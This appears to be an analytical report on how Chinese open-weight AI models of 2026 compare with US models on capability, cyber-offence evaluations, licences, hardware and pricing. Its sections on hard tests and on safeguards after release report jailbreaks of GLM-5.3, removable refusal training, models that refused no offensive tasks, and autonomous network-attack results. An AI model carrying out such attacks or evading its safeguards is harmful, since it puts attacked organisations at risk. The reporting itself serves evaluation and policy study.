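The fall from eight months to six is not good evidence that the gap was closing, because CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning, one of V4-Pro's weakest fields, and added a second cybersecurity test. The ECI, which covers V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 on one scale, does show GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier than V4-Pro had been, but further behind than Qwen3.7-Max.

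### The position in late 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further post-trained version of K3. The model scored 55 on the current version of the Artificial Analysis index, eleven points more than K3 and three fewer than Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranks it fourth.

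Six weeks later the gap was much wider. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points. Stronger American models, including Claude Fable 5.2, had come out in November.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which makes it easier to compare models from different periods. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used it to calculate how far behind each major open model was when its weights came out. He measured the lag from the first closed model that had matched or exceeded the open model's score, which gives the shortest of the possible answers. K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

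Moonshot offered both models through its API before releasing the weights, so the size of the gap depends on which date is used. Counted from the API launch, K3 was 84 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 52. By either date, the gap at release shrank by about a month between the two models. K3's 84 days are also more than twice the 37 days that the same rule gives on the Intelligence Index, although one firm publishes both scales.

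By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's gap had grown to 93 days, because Moonshot had released nothing better. K3 was 124 days behind at the same stage, 29 days after the release of its weights. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. The Chinese open models are therefore closer to the closed American models than the American open models are.

On the ECI, the American lead has grown in points. Fable 5 had the highest score in August, 162.5, about five points more than K3. In October, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are now 17 and 18 points below the record, more than the frontier usually gains in a year.

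K3.1 Pro is closer, but its position on the ECI has to be estimated. On the Progress Index it matches Claude Fable 5.1, which has an ECI of 166. If it also matched Fable 5.1 on the ECI, it would be eight points behind Fable 5.2. The gap is probably larger, because K3 did worse on the ECI than on the Progress Index. K3's Progress Index level dates from 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, but its ECI is more than a point below that of the standard GPT-5.5. The indexes can rank the same models very differently. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, while Astra shared first place on the ECI that month.

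Since August, the gap has probably shrunk slightly in months but grown in capability. The American frontier has sped up, so a three-month lag now means a larger difference in capability. The leading ECI score rose by 11.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, about twice as fast as Epoch's trend.

scaling01's forecast for Mythos Preview now looks too pessimistic about Moonshot. The earliest date in its 90% interval for the company was 7 November. If K3.1 Pro is anywhere near Fable 5.1 on the ECI, it passed the estimated level of Mythos Preview on 23 October, 6.5 months after Anthropic released that model.

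Cybersecurity is an exception. Epoch has a separate ECI for it, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on that index in October, with a score of 160. Mythos Preview had 165, and the leading closed models had reached 171. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

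## Hard tests that the developers did not choose

Kimi K3 led the public ranking for front-end code, but it scored less than half as well as the best American models on outside tests of hacking and research mathematics. A joint British and American government test in July provides the most detailed evidence. Later results for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 suggest that a developer can close much of such a gap within months if it trains for the skill.

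### The joint test of Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined K3's hacking ability. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI released the weights, and updated it on 12 August.

One test, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. It gets credit for intermediate stages, and the highest level is full control over what the target program does. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 computers, with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts at the network, with up to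 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks completed to the highest level, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps reached in The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The institutes did not name the American models included in the 76% average, as Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 completed no task to the highest level, so its 32% is all partial credit.

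K3 finished the whole network attack, The Last Ones, in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already finished it, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven attempts out of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone instructs it to and gives it initial access. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in April. Counting from that model's release, K3 was 100 days behind on completing the attack at all, but it was much less reliable than the best closed models.

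These figures are preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They based their estimates for the other models on more tasks and more kinds of skill. ExploitBench covers a single piece of software, so K3 might do better elsewhere. Informal results that thezvi collected are mixed. On a private security test called DeepSec, K3 was about level with GPT-5.5 and a tier below GPT-5.6 Sol. Another tester found that it did worse than Grok 4.5 on most of their security benchmarks.

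Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of one third would complete at most one of ten runs about 10% of the time. Luck is less likely to explain completing none of 41 ExploitBench tasks when the leading models averaged 20.

The Last Ones is easier than a real network. It has a route deliberately built into it, nobody defends it, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. TechInformed concludes that K3's completed run doesn't show how reliably K3 could attack real companies. But every model faced the same conditions, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any prediction about real attacks.

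As in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, the American models ran without their usual safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from them than these scores suggest. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

### Safeguards after release

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor requests, ban users and run separate programs that block dangerous requests. None of these measures apply to copies of the weights on private hardware. The copies keep any training to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often reverse it, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. K3's weak safeguards therefore became a more serious problem after 27 July, because Moonshot could no longer add filters for every user.

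Other Chinese models have similar weaknesses. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI's result was slightly more favourable, because GLM-5.2 resisted manipulation through prompts better than other Chinese open models. However, this offers little protection against someone who runs the model privately.

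Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of its simulated tests, despite Z.ai's two-week delay for safety work (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells a competing closed model, but the security research firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's offensive tasks.

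Defenders can use the same abilities. Before the release, Z.ai and Chinese security companies used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models in July to help fend off an intrusion attempt by OpenAI models. A defender may prefer a model that runs privately and doesn't refuse security work. But software owners need time to install fixes, and they have less of it when open models catch up to closed ones sooner.

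### FrontierMath

K3 was also far behind in advanced mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of math problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 300 problems, and Tier 4 has another 50 that are harder. Models can write and run Python code while they work, but only a correct final answer earns credit, according to Our World in Data. Epoch has published 12 of the problems, so developers can't easily train on the rest.

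In July, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old, on FrontierMath. K3 solved about 39% of the problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. These scores are probably for Tiers 1 to 3, although the article says they are for Tier 4. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, so a Tier 4 score of 39% would have put K3 ahead of it.

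GPQA Diamond, where K3 kept level with Claude Fable 5, is now too easy to separate the leading models.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch used to test GPT-5.2 Pro. That access could have given OpenAI's models an unfair advantage, but GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 problems and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. Anthropic has no such access, and its models also scored far above K3.

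### Longer tasks

Open models tend to fall further behind as tasks get longer. In its July study, which did not include K3, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks that tested specific security skills, from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a longer test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out nearly seven months before it.

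The DeepSeek V4-Pro preview was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest models for security work.

AISI considers the network results weaker evidence, because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because the next step was too hard or because the model couldn't sustain a long plan.

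Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If a model has the same chance p of completing each of 32 steps, and one failure ends the run, its chance of finishing is p³². At 93% per step, it would finish about one run in ten, as K3 did. At 99%, it would finish about seven in ten, like the best closed model. A test of single steps would show the two models only six points apart. This is only a rough explanation, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry them, but it suggests that a modest gain in reliability could close much of the gap on long tasks.

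Running a cheaper model more than once might also close the gap. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In a forum post, louismegatron used this formula to argue that earlier Chinese models could match American ones on long tasks with two attempts and still cost less. If p is 50%, a second attempt should raise the chance of success to 75%.

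But attempts at the same task are usually not independent. The research organisation METR found that on tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has a 50% chance of success, a second attempt raises the overall success rate from 50% to only 58%. Someone also has to recognise which attempt worked. This is easy if a program can check the answer, but much harder with a legal memo or a research plan.

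METR measures how models perform on long tasks more systematically than anyone else. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR earlier found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models performed similarly to leading models from late 2024. It does not appear to have published a time horizon for K3, K3.1 Pro or Qwen3.8-Max. In August 2026, the last Chinese model in its log was Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. Testing an open model takes extra preparation because METR has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and, since the tasks are private, keeps no data.

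### Skills the developers had not trained for

Training priorities may explain much of the difference between K3's coding and hacking results. DeepSeek's retraining showed how much a model can gain on the kinds of task it practises. Moonshot published no dedicated security test for K3 and may not have made security a priority. If K3 learned partly from American models that refuse hacking requests, that would also make it worse at hacking.

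Private test material also removes the advantage of having memorized the answers. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory in Irregular's tests after being told not to. Some of its correct answers therefore came from recall. Secrecy can't explain all of K3's poor results, though, because ExploitBench is public.

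GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that direct training matters. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai trained it specifically in security skills, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, compared with the 24% that AISI and CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2. If that figure is comparable, GLM-5.3 closed more than half of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the leading American models of July. Z.ai ran the test itself, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attacks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

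Outside testers disagree about how far behind GLM-5.3 is. In September, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for security tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry, using Epoch AI's security index, estimated six to seven months.

Task length may explain some of the disagreement. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, close to the 14% for Mythos. In Irregular's longer scenarios, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar assessment. Astra is newer, so that comparison overstates the effect of length. Even so, GLM-5.3 looks much closer to the American models at building a single attack than at carrying out a whole operation.

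### What these results mean for other work

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its hacking study, and K3 did well on some difficult work outside security. It was about level with Fable 5 at optimising GPU programs, and it beat Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of judgement in long computational biology problems. The GeneBench-Pro result also shows that K3 doesn't fail at long tasks in general.

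A harder coding test does show a large gap. Surge AI, a company that produces training data and evaluations, gave models 60 tasks in unfamiliar software systems. The models had to choose a design, notice hidden risks and recognise when technically correct code should not be deployed. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* lists scores of 16.7% for both Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro, 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 31.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, so the test separates Anthropic and OpenAI from the other developers, American as well as Chinese.

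AISI's results also show that open models are improving quickly. Through most of 2025, they were six to ten months behind in its security tests, while the models in the July study were four to seven months behind. K3 then got six steps further through The Last Ones than GLM-5.2, which had come out a month earlier.

AISI had planned to test K3 again after its weights were released. By early December, neither AISI nor CAISI appeared to have published that test, or any test of Qwen3.8-Max or K3.1 Pro. Meanwhile, AISI has tested American models on a harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately built route through it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off, broke into it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of K3's main rivals in July, never succeeded. AISI has so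 far reported results on this network only for OpenAI's models, but expects to test other developers' models.

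## What the licences, hardware and prices allow

Anyone can download the Chinese models of summer 2026, but some of the licences restrict who may sell access to them, and few users have the hardware to run the largest. DeepSeek attached almost no conditions to its V4 models. Moonshot AI and Alibaba require certain businesses to negotiate an agreement first, and MiniMax's licence for its video model excludes the United States and the European Union. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up more than 1.5 terabytes of memory, so most customers pay by the token for a hosted copy. Alibaba charges less than half as much as Moonshot per output token, but a typical benchmark task still costs about 30% more on Qwen3.8-Max than on K3.

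### Who may use the weights

DeepSeek released V4 under the standard MIT licence (Willison, *DeepSeek V4*, April 2026). This licence, common in software, lets anyone use, modify, host and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice. A company of any size can sell access to V4 without paying DeepSeek.

The Kimi K3 License, which Moonshot AI published with the weights, grants similarly broad permission but adds two conditions. First, a company that offers "model as a service" needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if its revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve consecutive months. Model as a service means giving outsiders access to the model, for example through an API, with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. Second, products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must display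 the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

The $20 million test counts the whole corporate group's revenue from all sources. A retailer with $25 million in sales that opened a small K3 hosting service would need Moonshot's agreement before taking its first customer. The technology blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot can therefore decide which established cloud companies host K3 and on what terms. The conditions also cover modified versions, so a host can't avoid them by retraining the model.

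Neither condition applies to internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products and certified hosting partners. Use counts as internal only if neither the model nor its output reaches third parties. A law firm that sends clients memos written with K3 falls outside that definition, but it needs no agreement because it isn't selling access to a model. The hosting condition also doesn't cover apps that build the model into particular features, or services that only relay requests to someone else's copy.

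Some reports mistakenly call K3's licence "modified MIT". Moonshot used that name for K2's licence, which added only the display rule to the MIT text. Willison (2026) pointed out on the day K3 was released that its licence had dropped the name and was more restrictive.

Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max is similar. It has the same display rule and a higher revenue threshold of $50 million, but it covers companies that sell "AI work assistants" as well as those that host models, according to 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) reports exemptions for internal use and for certain single-purpose and non-productivity tools. A bank or manufacturer with billions in revenue can therefore run the model for its own staff without asking Alibaba, so eWeek overstates the licence's reach when it argues that any truly successful enterprise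 building on the model will eventually have to pay.

The licences affect different companies, as four invented examples show:

| Company | DeepSeek V4 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank running the model for its own staff | No permission needed | No permission needed | No permission needed | No permission needed |
| Start-up hosting models, $30 million a year | No permission needed | Agreement with Moonshot | No permission needed | No permission needed |
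| Seller of a coding assistant, $100 million a year | No permission needed | No permission needed | Agreement with Alibaba | No permission needed |
| Cloud company hosting models, $20 billion a year | No permission needed | Agreement with Moonshot | Agreement with Alibaba | Security review by Z.ai |

The coding assistant is exempt from K3's hosting condition only if its customers use the model through the product's own features. If customers could send arbitrary requests directly to the model, the seller would probably count as a host.

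Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August, eleven days after the launch and three days before its own deadline. *GLM-5.3*, an examination of the release by the Italian company noze, found that the licence follows the MIT text almost word for word, with one addition. A hosting business whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion over twelve months must pass a security review before commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. This is the only condition in these licences that is explicitly about security, but it offers little protection because it applies to a handful of very large cloud companies, which can monitor their customers. A small group planning an attack can run the same weights privately.

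The smaller models mostly come with fewer conditions. Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash under the plain MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that is about as permissive as MIT and also explicitly grants patent rights. A start-up that switches from Qwen3.8-27B to Qwen3.8-Max to build a more capable work assistant would therefore move from a licence with no revenue limit to one with a $50 million limit.

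### MiniMax's excluded territories

MiniMax's licence for its H3 video model is the most restrictive because it depends on where users are. Shinku's *People in the United States of America can't use this model* quotes the licence's list of excluded territories: the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. People in these places can use H3 through MiniMax's API, but they need a formal licence to run the downloaded weights.

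MiniMax's *Any License Question Ask here!* attributes the American exclusion to its copyright litigation with major Hollywood studios, and the other exclusions to unsettled regulation of AI-generated video. The company can filter requests on its own servers for copyright and safety, but it loses that control once someone else has the weights. MiniMax describes the restriction as "not yet" rather than permanent.

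The application process seemed improvised. MiniMax promised to review each applicant's plans and safeguards, but one user in the same discussion was told that applying would bring access automatically. The form also required a company name, which left hobbyists unsure what to enter. Another user pointed out that people in the excluded territories can still download the files, so the rule mainly restrains companies that worry about lawsuits.

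### What the downloads leave out

A permissive licence is less useful if the downloadable model does less than the hosted one. The downloadable Qwen3.8-Max handles only text, and its largest omission is vision. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba trained the hosted version to check its work by looking at the rendered result. The downloadable model can write a web page, but it can't look at a screenshot and notice that a button covers the text. The hosted model's front-end coding results may partly depend on this ability.

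Qwen says users can extend the download's native context window from 262,144 tokens to 1,010,000, though they have to configure this themselves and find the extra memory. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* therefore overstates the limitation when it describes the download as lacking the full million-token window.

The download always reasons before answering, so even a simple question produces extra tokens. Users can reduce the reasoning effort from the default, "xhigh", to medium or low. Although smaller, Qwen3.8-27B is more complete, because its download accepts images and video and lets users switch reasoning off for individual requests.

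MiniMax held back more of H3. 华尔街见闻 reports that the modules that interpret the user's materials and regenerate the video at 2K stayed in the cloud, along with the code for a faster form of attention. H3 has three modules, and the download provides mainly the base model, which produces the low-resolution version. The downloadable version of K3, by contrast, does accept images.

### How much memory the models need

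All of a model's parameters have to fit in fast memory, and the space they take depends on how many bits store each one. K3 uses four bits for most of them, so its 2.8 trillion parameters take about 11.2 trillion bits, or 1.4 terabytes.

The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, and the difference comes from the format. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, which is too coarse for numbers that vary widely in size. K3's format, MXFP4, therefore attaches a shared eight-bit scale to every block of 32 numbers, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per number. At that rate, the 2.72 trillion parameters in K3's routed experts take up 1.45 terabytes. If the remaining parameters use 16 bits each, they add about 0.11 terabytes, bringing the total to 1.56 terabytes.

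Rounding parameters to so few bits normally makes a model less accurate. Moonshot rounded K3's parameters throughout post-training, so the model learned to work with the coarser numbers. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max in 16-bit and eight-bit versions, which take about 4.8 and 2.4 terabytes. Another company, Inferact, has produced four-bit versions, which need about 1.2 terabytes, not counting any scaling factors stored with the parameters. Those versions may lose some accuracy because Inferact rounded the parameters after Alibaba had finished training.

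A server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips has about 2.2 terabytes of fast memory, or roughly 280 gigabytes per chip. Dell lists its XE9780 server with B300 chips as compatible with Moonshot AI's K3. Once K3's weights are loaded, such a server has nearly 0.7 terabytes left for working memory. A million-token input to K3 takes up 29 gigabytes, so the server could hold at most about twenty at once. The eight-bit Qwen3.8-Max needs at least two of these servers, according to 华尔街见闻, while a four-bit version fits on one.

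NVIDIA demonstrated the eight-bit model on a much larger machine, the GB300 NVL72. This single rack of 72 chips has about 20 terabytes of fast memory, more than eight times what the weights need. Its main advantage is the fast connection between its chips, which can exchange 130 terabytes a second in total. A mixture-of-experts model keeps its experts on many chips, so each token's vector may have to travel to several of them in every one of Qwen's 92 layers, and an ordinary network would slow the model down.

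NVIDIA reports more than 4,000 tokens a second per chip, which would be more than 288,000 for the whole rack, and more than 350 a second for a single user. The two figures probably come from different settings, because processing more requests together gets more tokens from each chip but makes each user wait longer. NVIDIA also sells the rack, so it has an incentive to report favourable speeds. Two published speeds for the hosted Qwen3.8-Max are much lower, at 47 and 78 tokens a second.

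In NVIDIA's deployment instructions, one copy of Qwen's model runs on 16 chips, so a rack could hold four copies with eight chips to spare. Loading the model for the first time can take up to four hours. A more elaborate setup uses one group of 16 chips to process the input and another to generate the answers, which keeps long inputs from delaying other users' answers.

### What a small firm can run

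Few small firms will buy a B300 server, but several of the summer's other models run on much cheaper machines. Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 14 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so it fits on a well-equipped laptop. Its licence allows commercial use at any scale.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next needs more memory than Qwen3.8-27B but less computation. Its 125 billion parameters take about 63 gigabytes at four bits each, but only 6 billion are active for each token. Qwen3.8-27B isn't a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses all 27 billion of its parameters. Generation speed for one user depends largely on how many parameters the chip reads from memory per token, so Flash-Next could be up to four and a half times faster on the same machine. NVIDIA's list of suitable hardware for Flash-Next includes workstations with four RTX PRO 6000 graphics cards and clusters of DGX Spark desktop computers.

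Such a workstation has 384 gigabytes of graphics memory. That is also enough for DeepSeek's V4-Flash, whose April preview was a 160-gigabyte download. GLM-5.3-Flash is only slightly larger. *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses* (Park, 2026) lists it at 321 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active. At four bits, it would need about as much memory as V4-Flash. A firm with one such workstation can therefore run models that scored in the low fifties on the Artificial Analysis index in August, when K3 scored 60.

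A small firm that wants to use the largest models will realistically need a hosted service. Open weights still help, because several hosts can offer the same model. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* mentions privacy as one reason to compare hosts, since a customer can choose one that keeps none of its data. Moonshot's and Alibaba's revenue thresholds limit this competition, because larger hosts need permission to offer the models.

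### Prices per token

Developers usually quote one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and another for those it writes (output). Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max at $2 and $6. V4-Flash was far cheaper, at $0.14 and $0.28, until DeepSeek raised its prices in mid-August. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.

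These prices reflect more than the cost of computation. K3 and Qwen3.8-Max need nearly the same amount of computation per token, yet Moonshot charged two and a half times as much as Alibaba for output. Moonshot also charged more than three times as much for input to K3 as for input to its earlier Kimi K2.6, which was priced at less than a dollar per million tokens. Higher costs may explain most of this increase, since K3 does about three times as much computation per token as K2.

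The third price, for cached input, applies to text the model has already processed. It matters a great deal for agents, which resend their whole history at every step. Alibaba charged $0.25 per million tokens of cached input, an eighth of the normal rate.

An agent on Qwen3.8-Max might take 40 steps, read 100,000 tokens of new material and write 20,000. If the history it rereads at each step averages 50,000 tokens, it rereads two million in total. The new material costs $0.20, rereading the history from the cache $0.50 and the output $0.12, for a total of $0.82, so comparing models only by output price would miss most of the cost. Without the cache, the rereading would cost $4.

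### Why cost per task is fairer

The number of tokens a task requires also varies between models, so a model with a lower price per token can cost more per task. One model may reason at length before each step while another answers directly, and developers divide the same text into tokens differently.

Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by dividing the cost of running its Intelligence Index on each model by the number of tasks in the index. The figures below are from August and use V4-Flash's old price.

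| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash-0731 | 52 | About $0.03 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 57 | $0.40 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | $0.86 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | $1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57 | $2.03 |

Qwen3.8-Max is the clearest example of a low token price producing a high bill. It cost $0.27 more per task than K3, although its input and output tokens were both cheaper. It must have generated more than three times as many tokens as K3 if the whole bill was for output, or read about twice as many if it was all for new input. The actual mix of input and output isn't public, but *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* confirms that the model generated more tokens than its rivals. It also cost twice as much per task as Qwen3.7-Max, which scored eleven points lower.

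Another figure for K3's cost is $0.94 per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher than K3 at K3's launch, cost about $1.86. By either figure, K3 cost about half as much as Sol and less than half as much as Opus 4.8. That saving is much smaller than the difference in token prices between V4-Flash and Fable 5 would suggest. Chinese models also weren't always the cheapest at their level of performance. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored within a point of Qwen3.8-Max at about a third of the cost, though it was not open-weight at the time.

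Cost per task counts failed attempts as well as successful ones, so a model that fails cheaply looks better than it should. A customer cares more about the cost per success. If failures are easy to spot and the task can easily be retried, this is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs $0.86 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time costs $1.43 per success, while one that costs $1.13 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $1.26.

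The measure also leaves out time. For one of its security tests, Z.ai used speeds measured by Artificial Analysis: 40 tokens a second for K3, 47 for Qwen3.8-Max and 115 for GLM-5.3. At those rates, K3 takes about 17 minutes to write 40,000 tokens and GLM-5.3 takes about 6. The difference hardly matters for an overnight job, but a programmer waiting for the result may well pay more for a faster model.

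### DeepSeek's peak-hour prices

DeepSeek's very low prices did not last. At 16:00 UTC on 16 August, it raised them and introduced separate rates for busy and quiet hours:

| Output price per million tokens | Before | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| V4-Pro | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |

Both models became more than four times as expensive at peak times and more than twice as expensive the rest of the day. The price of new input to V4-Flash rose less, from $0.14 to $0.44 at peak times. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed peak rates for cached input of $0.014 for V4-Flash and $0.044 for V4-Pro. DeepSeek said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably", and Rai reports that the two rates are meant to move work to less congested periods.

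The peak hours run from 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time, according to APIYI's *DeepSeek is switching to peak/off-peak billing* (2026). They cover the Chinese working day and much of the European morning, but American office hours fall outside them. A customer who spreads work evenly over 24 hours pays about $0.85 per million V4-Flash output tokens on average, three times the old price.

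The increase also makes the $0.03-per-task figure out of date. If the whole bill rose in proportion to the output price, a task would now cost about $0.07 off-peak and $0.14 at peak times. That would still be about a sixth of K3's cost. V4-Flash had not changed since 31 July, so the new price reflects demand and DeepSeek's commercial plans more than the work the model does. The company was then raising money and preparing to list its shares.

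DeepSeek's higher prices apply to its own service, and the MIT licence lets other companies host V4-Flash and charge less. Resellers of DeepSeek's service have less freedom to set lower prices. APIYI, which sells access to many developers' models, announced that it would charge the peak rate for both V4 models at all hours.

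## Why the weights were released, and who uses them

A developer that publishes its weights lets other companies sell its model. Chinese developers have accepted this mainly because open weights bring them users they would otherwise struggle to reach. Rivalry and political encouragement probably also influenced the summer's releases. Software developers now download and use Chinese models heavily, but far more American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic.

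### Why developers give models away

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who has trained open models, has visited several of the Chinese developers. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he argues that most of them, like OpenAI and Anthropic, want to build the best model they can. They began publishing weights because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. A company there that would never send its data to a server in Beijing can run the weights itself or use an American host.

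Developers' behaviour since early 2025 fits this explanation. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) traces Chinese companies' turn to open releases to the success of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Baidu released nothing on the platform in 2024, but over 100 models and other items in 2025. Tencent and ByteDance each increased their releases eight- or ninefold. The strategy also won American customers. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi, according to *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026).

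By July 2026, though, Kimi K3 was so popular that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the model on their own hardware. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, seeking up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services.

Alibaba has a different commercial reason. A customer who picks a free Qwen model still needs computers to run it, and Alibaba rents them out. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company distributes Qwen through its cloud platform to businesses in markets including Southeast Asia and Africa. Cloud sales are a good explanation for Alibaba's years of smaller open releases, but they don't explain why it opened the Max tier in 2026. It had the same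 cloud business in May, when it kept Qwen3.7-Max closed.

Rivalry better explains that change. Alibaba promised an open Max model on 19 July, three days after K3's launch. It can't have trained the model in three days, but it could have decided to publish it then. Once Moonshot had promised the weights of a stronger model, Alibaba would have found it harder to sell a closed Qwen3.8-Max.

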